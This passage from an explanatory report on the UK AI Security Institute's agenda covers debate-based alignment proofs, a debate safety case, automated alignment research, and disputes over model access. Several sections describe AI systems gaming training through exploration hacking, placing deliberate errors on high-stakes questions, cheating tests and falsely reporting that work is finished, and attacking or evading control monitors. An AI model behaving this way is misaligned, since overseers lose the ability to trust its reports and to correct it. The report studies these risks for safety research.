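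Suppose Alice uses ten ranges and only one contains a factor. Bob can give each range a 90% chance of being empty while also saying that one of the ten certainly contains a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose an empty range, where Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she divides that range into ten and tries again, his error shrinks to about one point. She earns very little, and Bob's initial judgment that the number isn't prime stands.

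### What the proof needs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this works in general under two main assumptions. The first is that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in her own argument. The second is stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims must not greatly affect the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *δ*, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most *ρδ*, where *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is.

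Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The conclusion can therefore be certain to fail when each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, which gives *ρ* = 4. A proof with 100 essential steps is much more fragile. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors never coincide, the proof is certain to fail, so *ρ* = 100.

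The value of *ρ* sets the strength of the incentive. With *d* levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who meets both assumptions can expect a reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). Whatever strategy Alice uses, a well-chosen Bob can limit her average reward to that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error that he can reduce with more computing. Telling the truth therefore gives Alice the highest expected reward, but the difference may be tiny. With *ρ* = 4 and ten levels, training would need on the order of a million debates to pick up a useful signal.

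Bob's workload is another practical limit, because the bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

If no stable argument exists, Alice loses even when she is right. The method then fails to answer some questions that both debaters could answer, but it doesn't reward false answers. This is a sensible way to fail, though it could rule out much of mathematics, where conclusions often depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

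The first version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability was faulty. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected proof appears in the July 2026 version, which came out after Irving had left AISI.

### The debate safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what else a developer would have to show in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by inventing results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for about 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. To call the agent safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

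1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small, known fraction of cases.
3. The error rate will stay below a set limit while the system is in use, because the developer keeps training it.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

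Prover-estimator debate mainly supports the claim about wrong answers, and even that support is incomplete because the proof treats human judgement as the final authority. People can be wrong in predictable ways, and a debater could learn to exploit that. The team proposed assuming that judges are wrong on a small but unknown share of questions, and having the system report uncertainty whenever that many errors could change the answer.

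The claim about training has a more serious weakness. A model might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater could hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Training would then seem to have finished even though better strategies were available. Buhl and colleagues listed several possible ways to detect this but said nobody yet knew how to rule it out.

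The remaining difficulty is that even "a small fraction" of wrong answers can be dangerous, depending on which ones are wrong. If a system gives a million answers and 0.1% are wrong, it makes 1,000 errors. If these fall at random, most will be on unimportant questions, and a company can tolerate them as it does ordinary software bugs. But if the system can choose where they fall, it could answer every trivial question truthfully and save its errors for questions such as whether its successor is safe. Standard learning theory treats errors as random, but UK AISI accepted that a sufficiently advanced model might control them.

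Buhl and colleagues therefore assumed that every error would do as much harm as possible, and considered only settings where that harm would be tolerable. If *c* is the most harm one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions before the next round of training, and *T* the total number of decisions, then a perfect training objective keeps the total harm roughly proportional to *ck*√*T*. With 100 times as many decisions, the harm grows only tenfold. But this is useful only if *c* is small, so it gives no protection where one bad answer could be a disaster, and those are the cases that most worry people about very capable AI. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument for alignment from their sketch.

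### Results since 2025

Experiments have done less than theory to fill the gaps. In studies before the sketch, debate helped judges reach the right answer when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text only they could read. The benefit had not carried over to debates where the judge had the same information, which better test whether debate can make up for a difference in ability. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed how to train language models with their method as an open question.

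Recent theoretical work has also found a problem with debate that the 2025 plans hardly considered. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) shows that debaters who are honest and keep to the task can still disclose information that they shouldn't. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that a debate with an efficient honest opponent cannot in general keep the underlying proof hidden when the debaters and judge consult a black box, as they would consult human judgement. For example, if the proof that some software is unsafe includes a working attack, a debate about the software's safety may reveal the attack.

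The most serious doubts came from AISI's own team. Many AI companies hope AI systems will do much of the alignment research, with each generation helping to make the next one safe. In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this approach could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

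The argument starts from the fact that nobody can test alignment directly by giving a powerful system the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge what the results imply. People often misjudge such results, and most sciences recover because later experiments expose the mistake. In alignment, the mistake might come to light only after a company has released the dangerous system.

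AI could make these mistakes harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Current models already misreport their work under pressure. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and people can catch most such errors today, but much alignment research has no test that would reveal a false claim.

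Even correct studies can mislead when combined. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on a single assumption that has a one-in-ten chance of being false, that chance rises to one in ten. Copies of the same AI model are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not know which ones.

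Reviewers who know that AI-made research is unreliable might trust it less, and the main drawback would be slower progress. This caution would help, but they would still have to know how much to discount ten studies that only appear independent.

Bowkis and colleagues concluded that existing forms of debate are unsuitable for judging an overall safety assessment. Debate breaks a question into parts and assumes that the answers fit back together easily, as in a logical argument. A safety assessment combines many uncertain and related pieces of evidence, and experts still disagree about some of the parts. Buhl, Pfau and Irving worked on both this paper and the debate safety case, so some of debate's own supporters recognise this limit.

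Automation looks more promising where researchers can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) covers ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can detect. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, it warns that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also does not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

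To study the harder kind of work, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing which methods help a non-expert reach an expert's answer on questions that only the expert can judge. They also suggest giving AI agents the notes from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the researchers know how each project turned out but the agents don't.

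## What did AISI say a government body does best, and did outsiders agree?

AISI favoured solutions "best delivered by a government backed research organisation", but it did not explain, for each of its solutions teams, why a university or company would do the work less well. It argued more generally that its technical staff and its place in government would let it turn research into action by informing governments, shaping international practice, and acting as an independent technical partner to AI companies.

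AISI's best argument is that the state has knowledge it doesn't publish. In October 2024 the institute said that state-backed evaluators have unique expertise in assessing risks to national security. For example, if a model gives a partial account of how to make a weapon, an outside chemist can check whether the account is accurate but may not know which missing detail has defeated real attempts, while a government specialist might. AISI's partners include the NCSC, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and it developed its crime scenarios with the Home Office and law enforcement. After agents misbehaved in AISI's own cyber tests in July 2026, the NCSC helped the institute strengthen its security.

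The argument is convincing for weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. It applies less well to the theory of debate or to statistics for small samples, which a university could study without access to secret information. AISI applied the "best delivered" factor to solutions, even though its security ties mostly help it measure risks.

### Informing governments

Geoffrey Irving wrote the fullest inside account, *Reflections on AISI* (2026), shortly before leaving as chief scientist. In his first few days at AISI, he helped with the wording of the Seoul Commitments so that the technical details would be right. These were voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. He also reported that AISI's results on Mythos Preview had influenced the British and other governments. He wrote that much of the remaining activity happens out of public view.

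Irving was in a good position to know, but he may not be impartial, since he called AISI his favourite job to date and used the same essay to recruit a successor. Outsiders can't check the work AISI does in private. The best public evidence is the letter from AISI's leaders that Burnham read from at a parliamentary committee. AISI's warnings clearly reach the top of government, but it is harder to tell how often they change a decision.

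The agenda also named the US government as one of the main audiences for AISI's findings. According to AISI, the British and American institutes had already agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its cyber skills trailed those of the leading closed American models.

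### Shaping international practice

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's meeting in Seoul in July, which coincided with the completion of its first guidance on best practice.

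AISI's software may have spread its methods further than its guidance has. In 2024, AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for running evaluations. Several other national institutes, including the American one, now use it, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Institutes that share a toolkit can repeat each other's tests more easily, and they adopt some of AISI's choices about how to run a test without negotiating over them.

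On 12 October 2026, AISI took up the problem of getting companies to change how they build models, which is harder than agreeing on how to test them. In a post titled *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, it warned that AI had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, Burnham had committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems.

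AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wanted to develop best practice with them that might later inform formal technical standards. This is a reasonable start, because developers know their own systems best and nobody yet knows exactly what a good rule would require. But companies can ignore practices they find too expensive, and those that do may be the ones that need them most.

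The warning about development also affects AISI's own methods. Testing a model just before release is too late if the danger arises while the company is using it internally, for example to write code or do research, so AISI needs earlier access to information about what happens inside companies.

### Working with AI companies

In September 2025, AISI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it and its American counterpart non-public tools and details of safeguards. Such details make a test more demanding because an evaluator who knows how a filter works can target its weak points. An evaluator who has to guess may run out of time before finding them, which would make the filter look stronger than it is.

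AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. By July 2026 it was also attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally, which gave it something closer to the earlier access it needs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

AISI may not be fully independent of the companies whose models it tests, because it needs their goodwill and so has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. It has nevertheless published unwelcome results about named models, such as its finding on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. This is encouraging, but outsiders can't tell how many findings AISI chose not to publish.

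### The access dispute of September 2026

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg the next day. Trump and Burnham had met at the United Nations in New York two days before the story appeared.

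The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense, because if a new model can find serious weaknesses in software, a government may want to fix its own systems before more people can use it. A senior official gave Politico a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The official also described the request as existing policy for every new frontier model.

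Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. The company said that only a set of American organisations had access, and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access.

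The White House then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access to their models without coming into conflict with the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so AISI may have lost access for longer. The reversal allowed companies to share their models but did not require them to.

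The episode seriously weakened AISI's claim about its third route. AISI had lost early access to at least one of the most important new models despite its expertise and its record with Anthropic. The problem was that AISI was foreign, more than that it was a government body, since a British non-profit would also have fallen outside Anthropic's set of American organisations. An American evaluator, public or private, could have kept its access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri already see US non-profits as growing competition for AISI.

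### Would legal powers help?

Few outsiders seem to have assessed the agenda as a whole. techUK's 2025 briefing mostly passed on AISI's own account. The critic quoted by UKAuthority was speaking before the agenda existed, and objected to the change of name and worried about the subjects AISI was dropping. The more substantial responses came in November 2026, after the access dispute. These later respondents accept AISI's focus on frontier AI and ask whether it has the powers and the role it needs.

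The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues for powers in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It calls AISI's work "invaluable" but warns about relying on companies' goodwill. Under a voluntary system, a company may decline to let AISI test a model ahead of its launch, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when AISI thinks a model is less safe than the company does. Even if AISI had full access to a model and judged it dangerous, a developer that disagreed could still release it.

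The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including no legal power to get access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. It recommended acting on all ten and placing a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also wanted the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, so that AISI's research would inform the decision but AISI wouldn't have to make it.

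But a British law would have been of limited use in September. As the committee itself noted, firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and Britain has no jurisdiction over them. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if Washington told a company to keep the model from foreign testers, the company would probably obey and delay its British launch. Washington can also block releases. According to Stan, Bloomberg reported that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

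Legal powers might also make companies more guarded. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered details of their safeguards to AISI when it could not penalise them, and they might share only the legal minimum if it could. The case for powers is still strong where a company doesn't want to cooperate or disagrees with AISI about a model's safety. A dispute with another government needs diplomacy, and the committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.

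Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead looked for work that would keep AISI useful even if its early access became less reliable. They suggested that AISI help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems. It could help set the requirements for firms that evaluate AI for critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could certify those that meet them. They accepted that this would go beyond AISI's remit and would need a political decision.

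They also thought AISI could be an honest broker in international safety research, because neither of the two AI superpowers created it. It might, for example, develop ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Britain's distance from both Washington and Beijing could make AISI easier for other countries to trust, but in the September dispute it also made AISI easier to shut out.

### What belongs outside government?

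When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, he expected to give up technical safety research and advise on policy, because most of the safety work he would have wanted to do seemed to need a developer's models and computing power. In *Reflections on AISI* he called this "a bad take". Some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as reinforcement learning at full scale or work that needs full access to the internals of the most capable models, but people in AI companies can come to think that no other research matters. Irving blamed habit and some groupthink for the narrow range of strategies that companies try, and thought that independent organisations might pursue the effective ones that companies miss.

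He therefore attributed some of AISI's good work to its being part of the government, and some to its being an independent research organisation full of talented people. AISI's advice on the Seoul Commitments is an example of the first kind. Work on the theory of debate looks more like the second, since the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed neither secret information nor early access to a model. At least for alignment, this weakens the agenda's claim that AISI chose solutions a government body could deliver best, but it isn't a reason to avoid the work.

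Irving's history of the control team suggests that a public body also has reason to do such research because it can start before companies see a need. AISI can simply try to break the defences companies already have against an agreed threat, such as their safeguards against biological misuse. But no developer had control defences in place when AISI began its research on control, so researchers had to simulate them before attacking them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this general kind. Irving did not claim that AISI's research led to these deployments, but because of that research, people outside the companies had already studied how such defences might fail.

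Irving left to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, so his departure isn't evidence that he had lost faith in government research. He planned to keep advising AISI and to start a non-profit for alignment research. Irving, one of the inventors of debate, thought no single approach was "all that likely to work", so the non-profit would pursue several at once. This fits the agenda, in which AISI expected to broaden its alignment research as it found promising alternatives.

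### Should AISI pay others to do research?

AISI pays for outside research as well as doing its own. In the agenda, it listed grants among the ways it would promote work on solutions. In April 2025 it had already announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 each for research on systemic safety. The Challenge Fund, announced in March 2025, had the same upper limit.

The Alignment Project is much larger. On 19 February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced the project's first 60 grants and said new partners had brought its total funding to £27 million. If all of that went to the first 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, but AISI did not say it had awarded the whole sum.

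Sixty funded projects show that AISI can get researchers to work on the problems it cares about. They are weaker evidence that the researchers agree with its plan, because people also apply for grants when they need the money. Unpaid use of AISI's work is a better sign of approval. By May 2025, people had downloaded AgentHarm, AISI's set of tests for harmful agents, thousands of times, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had cited it.

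Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless gave "becoming a research funder" as an example of what AISI should avoid. They regard its technical staff as its most critical asset and don't want them spread too thinly. The concern is fair, since choosing good projects takes up the time of people who could be testing models. But AISI was already funding research before the agenda, so following this advice strictly would mean closing existing programmes.

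There is a good case for keeping the grants, because they let AISI support more lines of research than its own staff could pursue. If Irving is right that companies try too few strategies, paying independent researchers is a direct way to get others tried. The Alignment Project does this partly with other organisations' money.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop research programmes with ARIA, the British agency that funds ambitious, high-risk research, and to help decide which problems come first. This could allow a compromise in which AISI concentrates on choosing the problems and judging the results, and leaves more of the running of grants to ARIA.
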